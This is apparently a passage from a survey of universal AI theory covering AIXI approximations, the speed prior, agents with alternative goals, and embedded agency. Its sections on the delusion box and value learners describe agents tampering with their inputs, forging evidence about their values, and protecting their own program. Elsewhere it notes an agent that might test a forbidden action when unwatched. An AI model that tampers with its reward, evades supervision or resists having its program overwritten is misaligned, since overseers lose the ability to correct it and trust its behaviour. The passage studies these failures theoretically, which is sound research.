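CTW encodes the history in bits and predicts each bit from the ones just before it. A context tree specifies how many earlier bits to use in each situation, and each leaf of the tree counts how often a 0 or a 1 followed. CTW averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. For $D = 6$ there are more than 200 billion trees, but they share their parts, so CTW only updates the seven nodes on one path for each new bit.

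In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), each tree has prior weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is its number of nodes minus the number of leaves at the maximum depth. At depth 2, the tree that ignores the past has weight 1/2 and the four other trees have 1/8 each. To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture, samples promising actions more often, and takes the action with the highest average reward.

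The agent learned several small games from experience without being told the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it sees only part of the maze. Its prior is far narrower than AIXI's. For example, a short program prints the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, so Solomonoff's predictor learns it. A context tree of depth $D$ uses only the last $D$ symbols, which are all zeros by the end of any run longer than $D$, so it cannot predict when the next 1 is due. More data and more samples bring the agent closer to the best policy for worlds with a short memory, and greater depth lengthens that memory, but no finite depth is enough to keep track of runs that grow without limit.

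### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior allows general programs but gives slow ones less weight. *The New AI* postulates that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$. Strings that need more than a million steps therefore share a total weight that is at most on the order of one millionth, however short their programs are. Solomonoff's prior does not depend on running time, so a 20-bit program that needs a trillion steps counts as much as a 20-bit program that finishes at once.

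The speed prior's penalty on slow programs makes it possible to compute forecasts to any chosen accuracy, since a predictor can ignore programs that would take too long. Putnam's argument then implies that there is a computable sequence the predictor fails to predict. That sequence takes longer to compute than the forecasts, because producing it involves running the predictor at every step. Using the speed prior in effect assumes that the world takes less computation than such a sequence.

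The speed prior rests on a strong assumption, from which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derives that short futures are more likely than long ones. This is because the underlying algorithm works in phases of increasing length, and the chance that the history of the universe extends beyond the current phase is at most 50 percent. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan and colleagues later proved error bounds for speed priors under assumptions about the source of the data. Genewein and colleagues still consider agents of this type impractical.

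### Can an uncomputable ideal guide anyone?

Solomonoff thought an uncomputable ideal could still be useful, and called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for systems that learn. Philosophers defend other ideals of rationality in the same way, as norms that limited reasoners can approach to varying degrees but never fully meet. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine. Leike and Hutter set a stricter condition. They hold that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practice, and near-optimal AIXI meets this condition.

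Sterkenburg doubts that passing it provides much guidance. For any computable method, we can design a universal machine that runs only this method within some finite bound on computing time. The method then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for that machine, whether it is a large neural network trained to imitate universal prediction or a rule that always predicts 50 percent. Every computable approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, success on all computable sequences. Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for defenders of the theory. They answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that it is arbitrary by pointing to agreement in the long run, but the approximations are not guaranteed to agree.

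Sterkenburg's point about machines refutes the bare claim that a system approximates the ideal, but it has less force once we fix a machine and measure the distance. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) does this for an agent that plans with a learned copy of a universal mixture. The bound on the total squared prediction error contains a term proportional to $\kappa\eta/w$, where $\eta$ is the copy's extra log loss per training episode, $w$ is the prior weight of the environment the agent ends up in, and $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the agent's policy visits a situation more often than the training policy did.

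With $\eta = 0.01$ bits, $\kappa = 10$ and an environment of 20 bits, the bound is about 145,000. The error in one cycle is at most 2, so the bound allows the maximum error in every one of the first 70,000 cycles. Suwandi also proves that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. For infinitely many computable environments, some computable copy with the same training loss makes errors of this order.

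A planner makes this problem worse because it chooses where to rely on its model. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action yields a reward of 1 half the time and an untried action yields the same reward 90 percent of the time. If the training policy always takes the safe action, a model can give the untried one a 10 percent chance of reward and still have no training error. An agent that relies on this model chooses the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward.

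The result for value is more encouraging. If training covers both the ideal policy and the one the agent chooses, with a coverage factor of at most $\kappa$, the agent's expected reward under the mixture falls short of the best by at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2\,\kappa\eta}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is 0.37 for the numbers above and 0.04 for a copy with a hundredth of the training loss. The agent may still choose differently from AIXI wherever two actions are nearly equal in value.

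## Ideal agents with different goals

AIXI maximizes a reward that arrives with each percept, but its prior and planning would work just as well for maximizing another quantity. People who agree on a reference machine can therefore still define different ideal agents.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes four ideal agents with different goals, using a common template. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to every history $h$. Horizon weights determine how much an agent deciding in cycle $t$ values its utility in each later cycle. The agent takes the action with the highest expected weighted utility under its prior $\rho$.

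| Agent | Utility of a history | Horizon weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward | equal for the next $m$ cycles, then zero |
| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | halve with every cycle |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | equal for the next $m$ cycles, then zero |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the cycle $m$ steps ahead counts |

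AIXI is the reward-seeking agent whose prior is a universal mixture.

### Seeking knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make $\rho(h)$, the probability of its own history, as small as it can. $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the environments that fit the history, so a small value means the agent has ruled out a lot. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau presents this agent as fully autonomous, whereas AIXI needs a teacher to supply its reward.

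A closely related agent has the utility $-\log\xi(h)$, which measures surprise. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that both versions seek knowledge in deterministic environments. There, a percept can surprise the agent only if some hypothesis failed to predict it. In noisy environments, a percept can be surprising even when the agent learns nothing from it. Suppose a screen shows one of 256 random patterns in every cycle, equally likely under every hypothesis, and a lever lights a lamp under half of the agent's hypotheses by weight. The agent learns nothing from the screen, but an agent that seeks surprise will watch it anyway, because the screen provides 8 bits of surprise per cycle forever and the lever provides 1 bit once.

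Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this by measuring how far the agent expects its weights to move. If $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$, the expected information gain of action $a$ is

$$\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid hae)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid hae)}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

The screen now scores zero and the lever still scores 1 bit. Orseau and colleagues show that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. Unlike AIXI, this agent has no reward to lose by exploring. It also avoids inescapable traps, since it would learn nothing more there.

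### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put their four agents in a world with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's inputs. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that the box applies to the percept before it reaches the agent. The box represents any way an agent could tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

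The reward-seeking agent can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 in every cycle. If it gives probability $P$ to the box's existence, using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent expects without the box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r} .$$

An agent that averages 0.5 needs to be 67 percent sure the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 needs to be 91 percent sure. The agent is right by its own standard to use the box, because its utility is the number it receives.

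Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" here rather than theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to make $P$ high enough, but AIXI may stop exploring before then. The inequality also assumes that the agent expects the box to work as programmed. A dogmatic prior against touching the box could keep AIXI away from it.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Suppose a single observation would meet its goal, but reaching the goal honestly takes 11 actions. With weights that halve each cycle, the honest route is worth $2^{-11}$ and the box is worth $P/2$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds about 0.1 percent. This result depends on the agent's impatience. If early and late success counted equally, the box would offer no advantage over an honest route certain to succeed.

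The delusion box attracts the prediction-seeking agent because it can make observations easier to predict. A predictor makes roughly as many errors as there are bits in the hypothesis it has to learn. If it takes 20 bits to specify that the world contains a delusion box and 1,000 bits to specify everything else, the agent discovers the box after about 20 errors and can avoid most of the other 1,000 by feeding itself a constant signal. In a simple deterministic world that it had already learned, it would have no errors left to avoid.

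The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the box's program and learns nothing from the output. It can rule out more hypotheses by observing the world. The argument covers only a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and its conclusion is only that this version won't use the box all the time. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, and suggest such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But their agent is the original, surprise-seeking one, which could avoid the delusion box and still watch the noisy screen forever.

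They also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the informed reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact, because an intact program can always set the box to 1.

### Utility based on a model

The three agents that use the box judge their success by what reaches their inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts from the observation that people don't do this. For example, when Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen, Hibbard estimates their happiness from a mental model of the house.

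The proposed agent works in two steps. It finds the most probable program $q_0$ that explains its history, and then computes utility from the hidden states $z$ that this program might have gone through:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z) .$$

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the switch's next position, and it can replace its view of the switch with a picture of its choice. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it replaces its view, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. A picture that agrees with its guesses doesn't help, because the utility depends on the switch in the agent's model, and the model includes the fact that the picture is fake.

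*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues more generally that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, whereas a utility that counts the received reward "strongly endorses self-delusion".

It is hard to specify what the agent should care about before it has a model. A designer might specify "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must then find something in its learned model that fits the description. Hibbard accepts that this cannot work in arbitrary environments but expects it to work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about. The result also depends on the reference machine. Two machines can lead the agent to models that make the same predictions but have different internal parts, and the description may fit only one of them. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate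 model no longer needs to observe, so it has no reason to protect its observations.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds to the worry about inaccurate models by arguing that they cause much simpler failures than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's value learners treat the right utility function as something to find out. They start with a pool of candidates $U$ and choose the action $a$ that maximizes

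$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ runs over complete future histories and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function, given everything that happens in $h$.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The right utility function depends on where the customer is, so the drone should find out before it sets off.

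Suppose the two places are equally likely, deliveries to the home always succeed, and deliveries to the office succeed half the time. A drone that checks the customer's calendar and goes to the place listed has an expected utility of 0.75. If it can edit the calendar, and its rule for updating $P(U\mid h)$ treats every entry as true, it can write "home", deliver there and expect a utility of 1. A delusion box would serve the same purpose. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes this as shifting the evidence toward utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

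A better update rule would account for the fact that the drone wrote the entry. The probability that the customer is at home would then stay at 0.5, and forging the entry would be worth only 0.5. Whether a value learner deceives itself therefore depends on how its designers define evidence about values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) establishes conditions under which some agents have a motive to steer their own value learning, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

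### When rewards count

Agents that want the same thing can still disagree about when they want it. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a single reward of $1-1/t$ if the agent first takes a certain action in cycle $t$.

- Without discounting or a fixed lifetime, no policy is optimal, because it always pays to wait one more cycle.
- With a lifetime of 100 cycles, the agent waits until the last one and gets 0.99.
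- With the discount $0.95^k$, it collects 0.8 in cycle 5. With the weights $1/k^2$, it collects 0.5 in cycle 2.
- If it always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead, it plans to collect at the edge of its horizon. The edge moves with it, so it never collects anything.

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent has a constant horizon. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives an environment in which such a horizon produces the worst possible behavior, because the agent's preferences between two future dates change as the dates approach. The paper notes that designers nevertheless use such agents for all kinds of problems. In simulations with an agent that knows its environment, *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) found that hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to explain human inconsistency, could make the agent procrastinate.

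Requiring consistent plans rules out both of these, but still allows the fixed lifetime, the weights $1/k^2$ and every geometric rate. Some guarantees narrow the choice further. Kim and Lee extend their results for AIQI to other consistent discounts only if the weights fall faster than a geometric sequence, which keeps the horizon bounded. Their proofs rely on this condition, but it gives an agent no reason to care less about the future.

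### Death and the zero point of reward

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability missing from a universal mixture as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that, under AIXI's usual value function, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

Because death counts as 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether an agent prefers to live. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can either earn 0.7 in every cycle or take an action that kills it. It prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living gives −0.3 per cycle and death still counts as 0, so the agent kills itself at the first opportunity. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, such an agent avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative. In ordinary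 reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount. Here, a policy that ends the interaction avoids the loss.

They also prove that AIXI grows ever more confident of surviving on its actual path, whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 10 percent per cycle. After 50 cycles, it gives the deadly world a probability of about 0.5 percent. It would reach the same conclusion in the deadly world if it survived that long. Even while it expects to live forever, it may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it.

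### Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. If it reflects ignorance instead, many probability distributions are compatible with the agent's beliefs, one for each way of distributing the missing part over possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a generalization of the expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a non-negative utility $u$ and beliefs $\nu$, it is

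$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db ,$$

which equals the lowest expected utility under any of the compatible distributions.

In the previous section's example of a safe and a risky action, always taking the risk is worth 4/3 under the Choquet integral, and playing safe is worth 1. The only possible rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow a missing percept is a reward of 1 forever. If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the worst case becomes 0 forever, even though the environment never gives that reward. The value of always taking the risk then drops to 2/3, so the agent plays safe instead.

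Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral agrees with AIXI's standard value function whenever rewards are non-negative and include 0. The two can differ when rewards are negative. Under the Choquet integral, subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst continuation's reward by 1 in every cycle, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the suicidal behavior disappears. However, this approach is pessimistic, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify the pessimism.

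Their framework also replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history. Continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. It guarantees that an optimal policy exists, so the theory excludes the undiscounted payment of $1-1/t$. Under the death interpretation, the utility function must also assign a value to every finite history, so the designer decides how bad dying is at each point.

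This freedom has a limit. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, shows that if utility is unbounded and the hypotheses include all computable functions, then under a few further assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, but the largest number it can describe grows much faster, so less probable hypotheses can involve gains or losses large enough to outweigh their low probability. With finitely many actions and percepts, continuous utility functions are always bounded, so they avoid this problem.

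### Is any goal privileged?

All of this suggests that there is at least one ideal agent for every admissible goal, with further variants for each way of treating time and death. The alternative is that there is one goal every ideal agent would pursue, whatever else it wanted.

Knowledge is a serious candidate for the goal of a single ideal agent. An agent can pursue it without a teacher, and *AIXIjs* (2017) calls it an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". The later knowledge seeker also comes closer to being unique than AIXI, because it learns what every action would do, not just the actions it prefers.

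However, the amount an agent expects to learn from an experiment depends heavily on its prior. A test that separates two equally weighted hypotheses has an expected gain of 1 bit, but if the weights are 0.999 and 0.001, the gain is only 0.011 bits. Knowledge seekers with different reference machines will therefore run different experiments. Knowledge is also not the only goal an agent can pursue without a teacher. The prediction-seeking agent doesn't need one either, and it seeks predictable percepts rather than informative ones.

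Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a universal agent maximizes empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information, in bits, between a sequence of actions and its outcome. An agent that can reliably reach any of four distinguishable rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions don't affect the outcome has none.

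Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behavior. A mixture $\zeta$ of policies predicts what it will do, and in Hayashi and Takahashi's version a penalty pushes $\zeta$ toward the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They derive the relation

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \max\bigl[-D(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)\bigr] + \text{empowerment},$$

where $D$ adds up the divergence between the two policies over the coming steps. As the agent learns, $D$ goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment.

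The conclusion doesn't follow. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, and $D$ is the gap between them. If the agent's true empowerment is 2 bits and the gap is 0.5, learning raises the bound from 1.5 to 2 while the agent's control over the world stays the same. The gap can also close in a dead end, where the bound then reaches its maximum of zero, and nothing in the derivation makes the agent leave.

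The penalty is also a problem. The original Self-AIXI doesn't have it. In Hayashi and Takahashi's decision rule, a positive coefficient penalizes exactly the actions that $\pi^*$ favors more than $\zeta$ does. Their appendix calls the coefficient positive in one place and negative in another.

One of their own examples counts against the thesis. An agent chooses between two regions that yield the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They say that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent, whereas an empowerment seeker prefers the region with more actions. If the total expected rewards are equal too, AIXI is indifferent, so it isn't maximizing empowerment. AIXI prefers the region with more actions only when it expects those actions to lead to more reward.

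Agents with different goals may seek similar means, because resources and open options help with many goals. Hayashi and Takahashi attribute this older explanation of power-seeking to Alexander Turner and colleagues, among others, and contrast it with their own. Similar means can make ideal agents resemble each other without a shared goal, but the explanation doesn't cover every goal. For example, Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards gives up all its future options as soon as it can.

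## AIXI's separation of agent from environment

An agent built on AIXI's template is separate from its environment, whatever goal we give it, so nothing in the environment can alter its memory or how it makes decisions. Real machines lack this protection because the hardware they run on is part of the world they act on.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only with the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, and he never has to think about himself. Like AIXI, he is a dualistic agent, which interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts. Emmy is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, a part of the environment she reasons about. She is smaller than that environment and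 made of the same material, and her own decision is one of the facts about it.

Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems from Emmy's situation:

- **Decision theory.** Emmy has no function from actions to outcomes that she could maximize. If she knows that she will take a $10 bill and leave a $5 bill, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and working out what would follow from it means dividing by zero.
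- **Embedded world-models.** A complete model of the world doesn't fit inside Emmy's head, so the true hypothesis is missing from the list she updates.
- **Robust delegation.** Emmy can improve herself or build a successor, and she needs the more capable version to keep her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment.** Emmy consists of parts, and a part that pursues a subgoal such as making money may work against the whole.

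Critics have given three arguments that AIXI's dualism would make it fail inside a physical machine. Since no machine can run exact AIXI, these arguments apply either to approximations or to an imagined world where AIXI could run.

### The anvil problem

One objection to AIXI is that, if it had a robot body, it might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) develops this objection from three premises, in a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI.

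1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a computable program that turns actions into percepts. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of these programs contains AIXI.
2. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will choose all its future actions by the same maximization. No hypothesis can therefore predict damage to its memory or its reasoning.
3. An agent avoids an event only if it expects the event to lower its reward.

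If AIXI has never experienced such damage, it might expect to keep receiving percepts after the anvil falls. In one of Bensinger's examples, AIXI has noticed grit on its camera lens and expects to see better once the camera is smashed.

The second premise is correct, but Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI can still expect its percepts to end, and that it values this like a reward of zero forever. If rewards are non-negative and AIXI gives enough weight to the hypothesis that an anvil on a certain box ends all percepts, it will keep anvils away from that box, even if it doesn't believe that the box does its thinking.

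Bensinger's point about simplicity is harder to answer. A program that reproduces the agent's history but stops producing output when an anvil lands has to specify that trigger, so it will usually be longer than one that reproduces the same history and continues. Bensinger compares this to someone whose toaster has burned them in implausible ways all morning. They wouldn't conclude that the universe will end if they try to make toast again.

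If a supervisor lowered the agent's reward whenever it picked up an anvil, the agent would be learning to predict the supervisor. It would have no reason to avoid a danger the supervisor doesn't recognize, and it might test a forbidden action when nobody is watching.

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI with Hutter, proposes a different remedy. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest value doesn't determine what it does after a history containing actions it would never have taken. The usual extension accepts the recorded actions, as if someone else had chosen them. Wyeth's version replaces them with the actions AIXI would have chosen in each past cycle, given the percepts.

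Suppose the right lever gives a reward of 1, the left lever gives no reward, and a fault in the agent's circuits swaps its choices. The usual version of AIXI and Wyeth's version both begin by choosing right, so the fault makes them pull left. The usual version learns that pulling left gave no reward, so it keeps choosing right, and the fault keeps turning this into left. Wyeth's version learns that choosing right gave no reward, so it tries left and gets 1. Wyeth proves that, under any computable corruption of its actions, this agent does as well as ordinary AIXI does in an environment with the corruption built in.

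Engineers could therefore tamper with the agent's circuits, without damaging them, while it watches its own movements. It would learn that interfering with a certain box scrambles its actions, and it could infer that dropping an anvil on the box would scramble them permanently.

The theorem doesn't cover this last inference, which remains informal. The agent needs to experience tampering first, and it still can't represent its choices as produced by the box. Real approximations would also reconstruct AIXI's past choices imperfectly. Wyeth notes that an approximation given more computing power might mistake its own earlier, cruder decisions for corrupted ones. The remedy adds another choice that AIXI's definition leaves open, since the two versions can act differently after the same history.

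### An agent whose code can be read

Nate Soares designed a game that AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, cannot win. AIXItl runs on a robot called Rob, which carries cargo worth $1. A second robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100 and is willing to trade. But Omega will drop its cargo only if it finds, in the first eight registers of Rob's memory, a program that commits Rob to the trade. AIXItl controls only the output register, so it never gets the $100, however large it is and however long it trains. A short program written for the game gets the $100 every time.

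In a second game, Omega measures Rob's temperature instead of inspecting code. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a long computation that heats Rob up. A cautious Omega defects whenever Rob is hot, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle whatever it intends to do, so it is always hot and always gets 1.

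The argument assumes that a physical agent affects the world in ways that bypass its output channel, and that some of these side effects change its reward. Soares grants that we can design a game to punish any particular agent, but he thinks a sufficiently rational agent should be able to win these two games.

Wyeth replies that AIXI is uncomputable and so has no source code to read. He adds that such situations almost never occur and that people would fail in them too. For example, a patient whose doctor offers treatment only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern cannot rearrange their neurons to produce it. Wyeth also suggests treating some of the agent's thoughts as actions, so that it could choose which computations to run.

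The first reply works for exact AIXI but not for AIXItl. Such cases are plausibly rare for commitments written into memory registers, but less plausibly so for heat, because every computer uses energy and time. Treating thoughts as actions might work, but it means accepting Soares's main point. Two machines can follow the same policy and earn different rewards because one runs hotter. So finding the best policy for an embedded agent doesn't determine the best design. Legg–Hutter intelligence can't capture this difference because it scores only policies.

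### An agent that concludes its actions have no effect

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that an approximation of AIXI would probably come to doubt that its decisions matter. The agent runs on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire brings in its percepts and another carries out its actions. The agent has worked out the laws and initial state of its universe, and it compares two hypotheses:

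- **Model 1.** The agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire, and everything else follows the laws of physics.
- **Model 2.** The agent's actions are ignored. Physics determines everything, including what the computer in the box computes and sends.

Both models fit all the percepts, because the computer sends the signal the agent chose. But Model 1 has to specify where in the universe the actions take effect, which Christiano estimates takes 10,000 bits. By that estimate, Model 2 has about $2^{10{,}000}$ times as much weight.

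Under Model 2, every action leads to the same reward, so Model 2 doesn't affect the agent's choice, and stranger hypotheses could determine it. Christiano's Model 3 is like Model 2, except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, Model 3 is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. The agent would try the string, fail to get the reward, and move on to another hypothesis of the same kind.

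In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so they don't have to explain where the actions come from. He adds that hypotheses in which the environment computes the actions itself should cancel out when AIXI compares its options.

The first reply doesn't remove the 10,000 bits, because Christiano already treats the actions as an input and uses the bits to specify where those actions enter the physical world. The reply is stronger for a realistic agent, which cannot simulate its own computer and so cannot check most of Model 2's predictions. Christiano considers this possibility, but he expects an agent that can observe its own hardware to favor Model 2 anyway.

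The second reply works for Model 2, which adds the same amount to the value of every action. Model 3 would cancel only if another hypothesis with the same weight punished the same string. Even if such pairs cancelled to within one part in $2^{1{,}000}$, the remainder would still have about $2^{8{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1, and the reference machine would determine which actions the remainder favored.

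Exact AIXI falls outside the argument for a different reason. Model 2 requires a computable universe that contains the agent's computer, and no computable universe contains a computer that runs AIXI.

### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

These arguments are informal. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and couldn't find one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore study the most direct way to put AIXI's actions inside its world model. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts it with a universal mixture $\xi_U$, as Solomonoff's theory does. After history $h$ and action $a_t$, it gives percept $e_t$ the probability

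$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)} .$$

Joint AIXI then plans with these probabilities as AIXI does with its own. The denominator is never zero, because a universal mixture gives every finite sequence positive probability. Joint AIXI can therefore evaluate actions it is almost certain not to take.

Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI also updates the weights of its hypotheses on its own actions. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. Under the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and always gets nothing. AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either direction. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from going left and 0.1 from going right, because going left is evidence for the first hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

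They test joint AIXI in a simple environment, where each percept is a reward equal to the agent's last action, 0 or 1. The history then consists of pairs of equal bits, such as 00 11 11 00. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) remarks that any child would quickly learn to predict the second bit of each pair in such a sequence. It proves that for some choices of the first bits, Solomonoff's predictor never fully learns to do so, because the probability it assigns to the correct second bit falls below a fixed level less than 1 infinitely often.

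Joint AIXI can therefore fail in the copying environment if an adversary picks its actions. If the fixed level is 0.9, for example, 22 such cycles reduce the probability of the whole series of percepts to below 0.1, and further cycles push it toward zero. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the copying environment's fixed weight in its mixture keeps the probability of the correct percepts away from zero.

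Joint AIXI doesn't come to expect the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) point out in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the probabilities of the two possible bits add up to less than 1, by a margin that doesn't vanish. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, joint AIXI keeps expecting that it may die before the next percept arrives, whereas AIXI becomes increasingly confident of surviving.

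Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves this problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalized joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The proof comes from Lattimore and colleagues, who take each program that breaks the pattern and cut it off at its first mistake. Each shortened program prints one finite string. As the sequence grows, the total weight of these programs becomes negligible compared with that of the programs that print the correct continuation.

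That last step relied on an unpublished theorem that Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find publicly. They give a different proof for patterns that a program can always check, which include the copying environment. They also show that learning can be slow, because the errors on copied bits tend to zero but on some sequences have an infinite sum, as with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The sum stays bounded if the predictor treats the first bit of each pair as a given input, as AIXI treats its actions, so separating agent from environment has a mathematical advantage. For an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, AIXI's total error is at most $20\ln 2\approx 14$.

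### What remains unproved

Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make it fail. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 forever, and even the unnormalized predictor learns the resulting string of ones. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and a computable source produces such a sequence with probability zero. But joint AIXI need not be a computable source, so this doesn't rule out its choosing a harmful sequence.

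We also don't know whether normalized joint AIXI can learn stochastic environments against an adversary, though Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely. Even the original failure may depend on how we construct the mixture. Lattimore and colleagues state that their results hold for every universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use a broader definition of a universal mixture and think the failure occurs for some of these mixtures but not all.

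AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it may have no hypothesis that fits its own behavior. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions. Reflective AIXI avoids this problem by enlarging the hypothesis class to include agents like itself, and Self-AIXI can avoid it by learning to predict its own policy. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence removes the boundary between agent and environment and treats the agent as bits in the world's computation, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

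## Ideal agents that can model themselves and each other

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program computes AIXI's own actions. If two AIXIs play a game, each faces an environment outside its hypothesis class, so nothing guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

### The grain of truth problem

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer ran into the same difficulty in 1993. They proved that Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever, learning each other's strategies as they play, end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The proof requires each player's prior to give some weight to the strategies that the others actually use, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

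This is hard to arrange because the other players are also choosing best responses while uncertain about their opponents. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in that class their opponents use.

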